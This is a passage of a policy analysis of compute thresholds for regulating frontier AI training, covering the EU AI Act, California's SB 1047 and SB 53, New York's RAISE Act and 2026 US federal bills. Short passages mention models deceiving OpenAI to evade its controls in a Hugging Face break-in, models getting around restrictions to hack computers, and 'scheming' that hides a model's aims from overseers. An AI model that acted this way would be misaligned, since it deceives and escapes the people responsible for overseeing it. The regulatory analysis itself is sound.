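The rules also leave a gap just below the threshold. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and another trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The total of 1.05 × 10^25 is above the threshold. But the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so under the indicative test it is not a provider and has nothing to notify. The first company did only the original training, which was below the threshold.

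### When the same capability takes less compute

Developers keep finding better data, architectures and training methods, so a given capability takes less compute as time passes. If the compute required falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that once took C FLOP will take C / r^t after t years. For a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP at the start, two assumed rates give these results:

| Years later | Compute needed if it falls 3-fold a year | Compute needed if it falls 6-fold a year |
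|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

Under the Commission's assumptions about H100 chips, a company with 1,000 of them would need about 230 days for the original run. Three years later, it could train an equally capable model in about nine days at the slower rate, or just over one day at the faster rate. The original run used six times the threshold, but a run below 10^25 FLOP could match the example model's capability after about 20 months at the slower rate, or 12 months at the faster one.

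The Commission normally considers a language model to be general-purpose only if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. At the faster rate, a model as capable as those the 10^25 threshold was meant to catch would take only 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP to train, so it would fail even the usual test for entering Chapter V. The Commission could still include it as an exception if it proved capable of a wide range of tasks.

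The real rate is uncertain, partly because progress is uneven from year to year. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improvements can match a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new reasoning techniques, which appeared around September 2024, cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance roughly 10-fold. Epoch AI describes this as a rough figure that is based on limited data and varies with the benchmark. A 10-fold gain equals about two years of progress at the 3-fold yearly rate.

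These estimates describe particular techniques rather than yearly averages, so they can't show which column of the table is more accurate. But they suggest that a single new technique could leave a regulator's threshold badly out of date. Better estimates would require training many models to compare methods, which Erben and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive. They raise the possibility that the authorities could dedicate resources to such experiments.

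The most capable models may stay above the threshold even as training becomes more efficient. Developers have tended to reinvest their savings in larger models, and Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A company trying to build the first superintelligent model would probably use as many chips as it could get and end up far above 10^25 FLOP. The threshold is much less reliable for companies that come later with better methods and smaller budgets. They might not be far behind, since Epoch AI's review of 2025 concludes that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year.

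### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of another, usually larger model. The smaller model can acquire much of the larger model's skill without repeating the larger model's training. The Commission excludes that training from the smaller model's total operations, but it includes the operations used to generate the outputs if the outputs are not public.

Suppose the example company uses its model to generate 5 trillion tokens. Generating a token takes only the forward pass, or 2 operations per active parameter, so this takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The company then trains a new model with 50 billion parameters on those tokens, which takes 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The new model's total is 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, although it was trained on the output of a model that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

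If the company had generated twice as many tokens and thrown half of them away, the total would have been 1.15 × 10^25 and the new model would have exceeded the threshold. If it had made all the generated text public, the total would have been only 1.5 × 10^24, even though the new model would have been just as capable.

The Commission's exclusion of the larger model's training compute is still understandable. Counting it would add 6 × 10^25 FLOP to the total of every small model distilled from the example model, which would put even simple models that run on a phone in the strictest class. Neither way of counting separates weak distilled models from capable ones.

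### Reinforcement learning and GPT-5

Compute that changes the weights during reinforcement learning counts towards the EU total. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may now add more capability than one used for pre-training.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to count post-training compute. Post-training usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and they knew of no case above about 14% apart from one small robotics model. A year later, Erben and colleagues reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. Their study, which Heim also co-wrote, recommends counting all compute that directly changes a model's weights. They say they would probably not have anticipated the shift toward post-training if they had written a year earlier.

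GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the clearest case of the problem. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI probably used less compute to train it than to train its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. In Epoch AI's illustration, which uses round numbers, a company using the older methods might spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, it could reach the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. OpenAI therefore had good reason to focus on post-training a smaller model, especially as scaling up the new methods on a larger one would have required experiments it didn't have time for.

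A regulator who ranked GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 by training compute would probably have placed GPT-4.5, the weaker model, higher. However, OpenAI has not published the exact figures, and Epoch AI's estimate covers only the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5. The comparison also does not show that GPT-5 fell below 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of the total. Further gains would then again require more compute overall, so Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-4.5. That would support Heim and Koessler's view that compute remains a useful guide over the long run. But Epoch AI also observed that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its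 training compute, while the largest training runs grew about five-fold a year. The largest models in that period were often not the best ones, which is closer to what Hooker feared.

### Compute spent at the time of use

A model can also become more capable after training if it gets more time to work on a problem. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers and performs better on many tasks when it reasons for longer. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini, a far smaller version, could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics.

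The example model needs about 10^15 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens, and about 10^17 if it writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers. The reasoning may make its answer much better, but its training compute is 6 × 10^25 FLOP in both cases. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the EU threshold as not addressing the compute a model uses to answer. The paper still considers thresholds useful for screening models at the training stage, but not for governing what happens afterwards.

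If the company keeps the 100,000 tokens private and later trains its next model on them, the compute that produced them counts toward that model's total. The distinction between training and use will be even harder to apply to models that keep learning while customers use them. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that if all the compute spent on running such a model counted as training, almost any popular model would eventually cross the threshold.

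### A fixed line or a movable one

As chips get cheaper and companies buy more of them, more models will cross a fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts with 90% confidence that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If all of them reached the EU market and the AI Office's evaluation unit still had 36 people, there would be about three to nine models per person.

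Many of those models will be ordinary by then. The Austrian regulator RTR also puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. The threshold will still apply to that model however far it falls behind newer ones, unless Meta persuades the Commission to make an exception. Distilled and efficiently trained models can be more capable and still fall below the threshold.

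Under Article 51(3) of the Act, the Commission can change the threshold or add benchmarks through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* still listed the threshold as 10^25. Erben and colleagues had recommended raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, so that the AI Office could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. At 10^26, the example model would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

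Lawmakers could also tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* considers a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest, and its median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would meet this test from 2025 to 2028. That is a manageable number, but a company planning a run could not be sure which rules would apply when the run finished. If the largest run so far took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 and the example model would be covered. If a competitor then completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^26, and the example model would no longer be covered, even though it had not changed.

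The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run. Erben and colleagues observe that DeepSeek was the only company with reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or use of compute. The Commission learns from Article 52 notices about companies that plan to sell in the EU, but a competitor that keeps its largest model in-house might not send a notice.

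Even a well-informed regulator would have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, while limited staff and better societal defences against a given capability are reasons to raise it. Erben and colleagues think the choice depends on whether the regulator wants to learn what is coming next or to cover every model that has reached a certain capability. A threshold that rises with the largest training runs serves the first aim, because it picks out models that may be able to do something new. It fails the second, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after others overtake it. Both aims matter for superintelligence, because the first such model and cheaper versions of it would all be dangerous.

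Some of these errors are tolerable under the AI Act. A provider whose harmless model is above the threshold has unnecessary work to do, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. Both errors would be more serious if a law used the same threshold to prohibit training. The law would stop harmless projects, and a dangerous run below the threshold could finish before anyone noticed. Compute is a good enough basis for deciding which runs an authority should be told about, but the evidence since 2024 makes it a much weaker basis, on its own, for deciding which runs may go ahead.

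### Triggers other than compute

An alternative is to measure capability directly, which Article 51(1)(a) already allows. In another study for the Joint Research Centre, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose scoring models in domains such as logical reasoning and combining the scores into a single measure of generality. Heim and Koessler agree that capability is a better guide to risk than compute, but it is harder to measure and cannot be measured before a model is trained.

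A company can forecast its benchmark scores from smaller runs, but such forecasts are weakest on individual tasks, which is where the dangerous skills are. Testing the model at intervals during training would give better information, but only after the run has started. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model's abilities and tendencies are hardest to determine during training, and that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Also, if capability were the only trigger, a company would have no duty to run the test that would show the rules apply to it.

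Another candidate is effective compute, which adjusts training compute for the efficiency of the methods used. It would correct for the drift shown in the table above, but only if the regulator knew how fast efficiency was improving, including through techniques that companies keep secret.

The Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes measuring how widely people use a model. This measure suits harms that grow with the number of users, such as those from a biased model. It does not help with a model in training, which has no users, or with one that only a few hundred engineers use to build its successor.

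Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. Their trigger is a characteristic of the developer, such as its annual spending on AI research or compute, and the duties would cover the company's activities as a whole. They estimate that only five to ten firms in the United States develop frontier systems. A company that met the test would have duties before it began any particular training run, and regulators wouldn't need to decide how much of a distilled model's compute to count. The duties could also cover matters that have little to do with any one model, such as protecting secret algorithms or detecting employees who sabotage safety systems.

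This proposal deals with the example company better than the compute threshold does. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the ten-week run would cost about $68 million. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a developer of that size could pay for the run with less than 1% of its quarterly budget. A law that applied to the whole company would cover such a developer whether it spent the money on one large run or many small ones, and whether or not it meant to sell the result.

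Spending thresholds go out of date too. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by late 2026. A threshold of $400 million a year would have just covered Anthropic in 2023 but would be about 1% of its spending by late 2026. By then, it might also cover many companies far from the frontier. A company could also divide its spending between subsidiaries or partners, so the law would need rules for adding it up.

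A company-based trigger also does not show which training run is dangerous. An authority that wanted to stop a dangerous run would still need some measure of the run itself, and planned compute is the only measure in this group that exists before training starts. A law could use spending to determine which companies must report, and compute to determine which of their runs they must report in advance.

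Neither the EU's threshold nor Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover a small company that reaches the same capability a few years later. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take less than 4% of that in three years. The training run would then need about 208,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $420,000 at the same price per chip-hour. A company with a budget of half a million dollars would be far too small for Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger. Their proposal concerns large developers, and they do not claim that it should be the only way to regulate AI.

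## California's vetoed bill on duties before training, and the laws that followed

Lawmakers in the United States have come closer than the EU to regulating training itself. In 2024 the California Legislature passed a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers before they began a large training run. The governor vetoed it, and the state laws enacted since rely mainly on publication and reporting.

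### Federal reports on training, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required companies to tell the federal government about models they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the AI Act's threshold. They also had to report how they protected the training process and the model weights, and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP.

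The duty began when a company planned to train a model, whether or not it meant to release that model. The order gave the government information but no power to refuse or stop a training run. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### What SB 1047 required before training

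California's Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, used the same figure of 10^26 FLOP but required much more than a report. The California Legislature's final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It separately covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

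A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million H100 chip-hours on the Commission's assumptions. At $2 per chip-hour it costs $112 million, so the compute and cost tests nearly coincide. If the price had fallen below about $1.78, the same run would have cost less than $100 million and the bill would not have covered it. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but the cost threshold would have risen only with inflation.

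Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. (A stolen copy would be beyond its reach.)

The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The protocol had to state the conditions for a full shutdown and describe how the tests addressed the possibility that the model could help create another covered model in a dangerous way, which is the concern behind recursive self-improvement.

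Further duties applied before the developer used the model for anything other than training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. The developer had to assess the model and put safeguards in place, and could not use it if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. These duties therefore covered internal use, whereas under the AI Act that coverage has to be argued for. Even using a model to train its successor would probably have triggered them, because the exception was for training "the covered model" and a successor is a different model.

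The bill would also have placed duties on companies that rent out computing clusters. When a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down the resources being used. This would have given the state a source of information other than the developer. But the duties applied only to clusters with a peak capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100 chips at the peak speed the Commission uses. A customer renting 20,000 chips on a smaller cluster could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 17 weeks without triggering these duties.

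### How this differed from a licence

Like a building code with no permit requirement, SB 1047 set rules but did not require any authority to approve the protocol or the training run. Before training, the developer had to publish its protocol, with redactions where necessary, and send the published version to California's Attorney General, who could ask for the full text. The developer could then begin without waiting for an answer.

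The bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations and guidance, including changes to the compute thresholds. The board would not have decided whether a particular company could train a particular model. From 2026, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year, but they would not have needed an audit to start a training run.

Under the bill, the Attorney General could have sued over a violation and asked for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. If a company had begun training without the ability to shut the model down, a court could presumably have ordered it to stop until it had that ability. Violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could also have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, or up to 30% for repeat violations. On a $112 million run, the maximum for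 a first violation would have been about $11 million.

The design's main weakness was that developers would have written their own protocols. The Attorney General would have had to persuade a court that a protocol fell short of "reasonable care", possibly in the middle of a ten-week run and against a company that knew far more about the model. The protocol also didn't have to include a start date or a compute budget, so the state could have received one without knowing when a run would begin or how large it would be. Still, in SB 1047 a legislature passed a training-stage rule that would have created a legal route to stopping a run because of what the model might do.

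### The veto and the reasons for it

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and thought that a California-only approach might well be warranted. But he objected to how the bill chose its targets. He argued that it selected models by their cost and number of computations, regardless of whether a system "is deployed in high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He also argued that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

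Newsom's reason is close to the reasoning behind the European Commission's 2021 proposal. But a model still in training has not been deployed, so a test based on deployment could not identify a dangerous one in time. His reason therefore assumes that the danger comes from use, which premise 2 of the central argument disputes. His message does not discuss dangers that arise before deployment.

The complaint about basic functions is stronger against the duties the bill applied when a model was used. A company that used a covered model only to summarise emails would still have had to assess it for critical harm. But the same weights can be used to summarise an email and to plan a cyberattack, so it makes some sense to assess the model rather than the task.

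Newsom's better argument was that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, and that the public could gain a false sense of security. The biology model ESM3 was trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of SB 1047's threshold. However, this is a better reason to cover more models than to cover none. Executive Order 14110 had already addressed the problem in biology by setting a lower threshold for models trained on biological data, and ESM3 exceeded it.

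Wiener called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" whose decisions affect public safety, according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*. His reply concerns accountability and does not address deployment, but the legislative record already contained a more direct answer. *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, opens with a statement by current and former employees of frontier AI companies warning of a loss of control of autonomous AI systems, possibly resulting in human extinction. That risk does not depend on whether a customer has installed the system in a hospital or a bank.

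### What California enacted instead

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to work out a policy for frontier models. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed Senate Bill 53, also by Wiener, which took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

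California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10^26 FLOP and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it. It drops the cost test and applies its main duties only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

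Several parts of the framework apply even if a model is never released. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights and manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use.

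According to a California Legislature analysis of the final amendments, lawmakers removed the internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made these summaries confidential. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Companies must publish a transparency report on each new model, but only when they make the model available to others.

SB 53 imposes no duty that a company must meet before its first large training run. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of a model that it intends to train with more than 10^26 FLOP. From then on, the framework duty can apply if the company has enough revenue. But the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than that amount of compute, so a company might argue that a half-trained model isn't one yet. Similar wording causes the dispute over the AI Act.

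SB 53 doesn't expressly let anyone stop a training run. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty if a large developer breaks its own framework, so a company whose framework promised a pause at a certain capability would risk a penalty for continuing. But the company can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The incident rules are also narrower than SB 1047's. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most categories of incident require someone to have been hurt or a catastrophic risk to have materialised. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably qualify only if the models had deceived OpenAI to evade its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of a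 model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

The definitions may still change. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, includes a yearly review starting in 2027. The reviewers must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

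### The example model, never released

Suppose the company behind the example model is based in California and never releases the model. Its training compute of 6 × 10^25 FLOP is below the threshold in both bills, and its cost of about $68 million is also below SB 1047's cost threshold. SB 53 would cover the model only if later training added more than 4 × 10^25 FLOP, two-thirds of the compute used in pre-training.

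If the company trained a larger version with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, at a cost of about $225 million, and used it only to help build a successor, the duties would differ as follows.

| Stage | SB 1047 | SB 53, revenue above $500 million | SB 53, lower revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Security, ability to shut down, written protocol | No duty specific to the run | None |
| Once the model has passed 10^26 FLOP | Follow the protocol; report incidents | Follow the published framework; report incidents | Report incidents |
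| Before internal use | Assess the model; no use if the risk is unreasonable | Review safeguards as the framework describes | None |
| During internal use | Yearly outside audit | Regular confidential summaries of risk assessments | Report incidents |

The last column shows a serious gap in SB 53. A laboratory funded by investors and trying to build a superintelligent model in private could spend billions on training and have no revenue. Unless an affiliate's revenue took it over the limit, it would not have to produce a framework or summaries of internal-use risks. SB 1047 avoided this by measuring what the company spent on the model, but it had smaller gaps. For instance, a developer had to keep its protocol for as long as the model was available for commercial or public use plus five years, which gives no clear period for a model that is never made available.

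### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to write a safety protocol before deploying a frontier model, and prohibited deployment if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the bill close to SB 53. Companies must publish a framework describing how they manage risk, and must report safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. As in California, the framework requirement applies once a developer falls under the law and reports on individual models are due at release, but neither is a condition for starting a training run.

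Illinois's Senate Bill 315 requires independent audits from 2028, a check that California gave up with SB 1047. The starting date doesn't depend on the release of a particular model. An auditor could find problems that a company's own reports leave out. But an audit does not authorize training, and an audit after a ten-week training run can only help with the next run.

### Whether federal law would displace the state laws

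In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress could displace such laws, and in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft has no legal effect, but if enacted it would partly displace state AI laws. It would mainly set reporting and audit duties, unlike the 2026 federal bills that would restrict training.

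Section 121 would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development includes training, fine-tuning and deciding before deployment whether a model is safe enough. States therefore could not enforce duties before training like those in SB 1047, and probably could not enforce much of SB 53's framework. They could still regulate what happens once a model is deployed, and apply general laws such as negligence law.

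The draft's effect on state rules about internal use is less clear. Elsewhere in the draft, deploying a model means making it available to a third party. Section 121 has its own definition, which requires only that the model be available "for use". If giving a model to the company's own engineers counts as deployment, California could keep its rules on internal use. Otherwise, those rules concern development and would be displaced.

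The U.S. House of Representatives draft's federal duties would replace some of what the states lost. Large developers would need a framework that covers internal use, and federally licensed auditors would examine these developers twice a year. If a model developed new capabilities, possibly during training, that invalidated an earlier finding that its safeguards were adequate, the auditor would have seven days to tell the government. The US Attorney General could ask a court to make a company comply, but the draft would not require a company to have its safeguards approved, or even in place, before a training run.

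The timing is also awkward, because the ban on state laws would take effect immediately while companies would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. The ban and these duties would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. A company would not count as a frontier developer if its revenue, including its affiliates', was $50 million or less. If such a company trained the larger version of the example model and kept it in-house, the draft's framework and audit duties would never apply to the company, and for three years no state could make a law specifically about that training run.

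## The 2026 US proposals to ban, condition or slow training

The state laws enacted after the veto of SB 1047 let each company decide whether to go ahead with a training run. In 2026 two members of Congress, the head of a leading AI company and a group of AI forecasters proposed taking at least part of that decision away from companies. Their proposals range from prison terms for building superintelligence to a waiting period before a new model may help build its successor. None had become law by December 2026.

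### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. The bill would temporarily pause the development of advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Casar told reporters that it targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

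The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill's pause generally covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a figure the sponsors' own summaries leave out. The AI Act uses the same threshold but requires a company that expects to cross it to notify the European Commission, whereas the bill would require the company to stop. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that had not yet been released.

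The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. That could take a long time. The EU didn't have to create a cabinet department to set up its AI Office, but two years after the AI Act entered into force, the office had only 36 people evaluating models.

The pause could also affect companies far from the frontier. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. As The Standard describes the pause, a small American firm would violate it by fine-tuning this model for a few hundred dollars. A developer would also violate it by retraining a released model to fix a dangerous flaw, unless an exception applied.

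Once the pause ended, companies would have to send the department their plans before developing an advanced system and get its final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The word "final" suggests that the department would also have a say earlier, but much would depend on the rules it wrote. A company that kept its model in-house would not need the final approval, but the department would still monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle, and the ban on superintelligence covers development as well as deployment.

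Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a 10-year ban from the AI industry. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

Suppose the company behind the example model is based in California and wants to start its ten-week run during the pause. The pause would prohibit the run because of its planned 6 × 10^25 FLOP, even if the company never meant to sell or release the model. This duty would apply before training began and would give a public authority clear grounds to stop the run. Under SB 1047, stopping it would have depended on a court's judgment of the company's safety protocol.

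### What the ban would prohibit

The permanent ban depends on what a system can do, and the sponsors changed their description of the covered capabilities within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

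Some models in use at the time might have met that definition. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that equals human reasoning, which would include matching it across a broad range of tasks.

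The release that accompanied the bill's introduction set a higher threshold. In the text reposted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, superintelligence "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". This definition is less likely to cover existing models, but it doesn't specify which humans to compare them against. A model that beats the average adult in eight of ten tested domains, but the best specialists in only two, would be superintelligent compared with the average adult but not with the specialists. The result also depends on who chooses the ten domains.

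The second part of the definition covers systems capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. This describes the danger more explicitly, but nobody can test for it directly, because a successful demonstration would cause the catastrophe. A regulator would have to infer it from lesser abilities, such as breaking into computers or deceiving testers.

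The bill would therefore also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. A ban on precursors can take effect before a system becomes uncontrollable, but it is more likely to cover systems that people already use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) raises this objection, arguing that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors do claim in their release that AI models can already get around restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research on smarter AI.

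The sponsors might not see this as a mistake. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" some dangerous capabilities, including AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. The department would also supervise the removal of such capabilities, so a model that had them might be kept in an altered form. The objection still applies to the bill's broad wording. Deceiving humans, for example, could cover both a model that bluffs in a card game and one that hides its actions from its developer, and a criminal law has to distinguish the two.

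The ban's other difficulty is timing. Developers usually learn what a model can do by testing it after training has finished or is well advanced. If the ban applies only once a test shows superintelligence, the system already exists by then, and someone may have stolen it before the department can supervise its destruction. If the ban also covers attempts, a court has to decide what the company could have known when the training run began.

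In American criminal law, "recklessly" usually means that someone knew of a substantial risk and ignored it. A researcher who forecast that a training run might produce superintelligence and went ahead would be easier to convict than one who had made no forecast. Unless the new department required forecasts, the law would give companies a reason to avoid making them.

Another objection, from the Washington think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is that banning advances in AI would give up medical and scientific progress, higher productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF (2026)). Casar answered this kind of worry by saying that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. That is a fair reply for systems below the threshold but not for frontier models, where the bill's sponsors knowingly accept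 the loss. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, takes a middle position in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He thinks a temporary pause may be necessary and an AI agency certainly is, but he opposes a ban that is both permanent and limited to one country.

### Federal testing before deployment

An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would bar companies from deploying advanced systems that had not been through federal testing, but would not restrict training. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and companies that failed to comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

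The testers would use standardised and in some cases classified tests to estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". Biometric Update reports that these include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior", which generally means that a model hides its aims from its overseers. The bill also defines artificial superintelligence, which Congress Docket summarises as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods, outperforms humans across domains and could modify itself to escape human control. S. 2938 doesn't ban such systems, so a company would not risk prison over how that definition is interpreted.

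Testing a finished model is much easier than judging a planned one. But a company could finish training a model and use it in-house before any federal test was due. The example model, at 6 × 10^25 FLOP, would fall below the bill's threshold. The minimum fine of about $90 million a quarter is also small for the largest developers, at less than 1% of what Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure by late 2026.

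S. 2938 has influenced other proposals. A summary from Sen. Blackburn's office describes a Department of Energy evaluation programme with the same name and a similar purpose. The Frontier Act, in the text published by Rep. Trahan's office, is closer to California's SB 53. It applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one, and defines the framework expected of developers as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk.

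### Amodei's five principles

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Frontier models would undergo technical testing, and the government would block or reverse the release of any that failed.

Anthropic published a legislative framework at the same time. Its rules would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Unlike SB 53, the spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with no revenue.

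By September Amodei's position had hardened. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives two reasons: the growing use of AI to build its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face that summer. On 30 November he proposed five principles for a federal law that would apply to training as well as release. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them as follows:

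- Companies would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and would report serious incidents.
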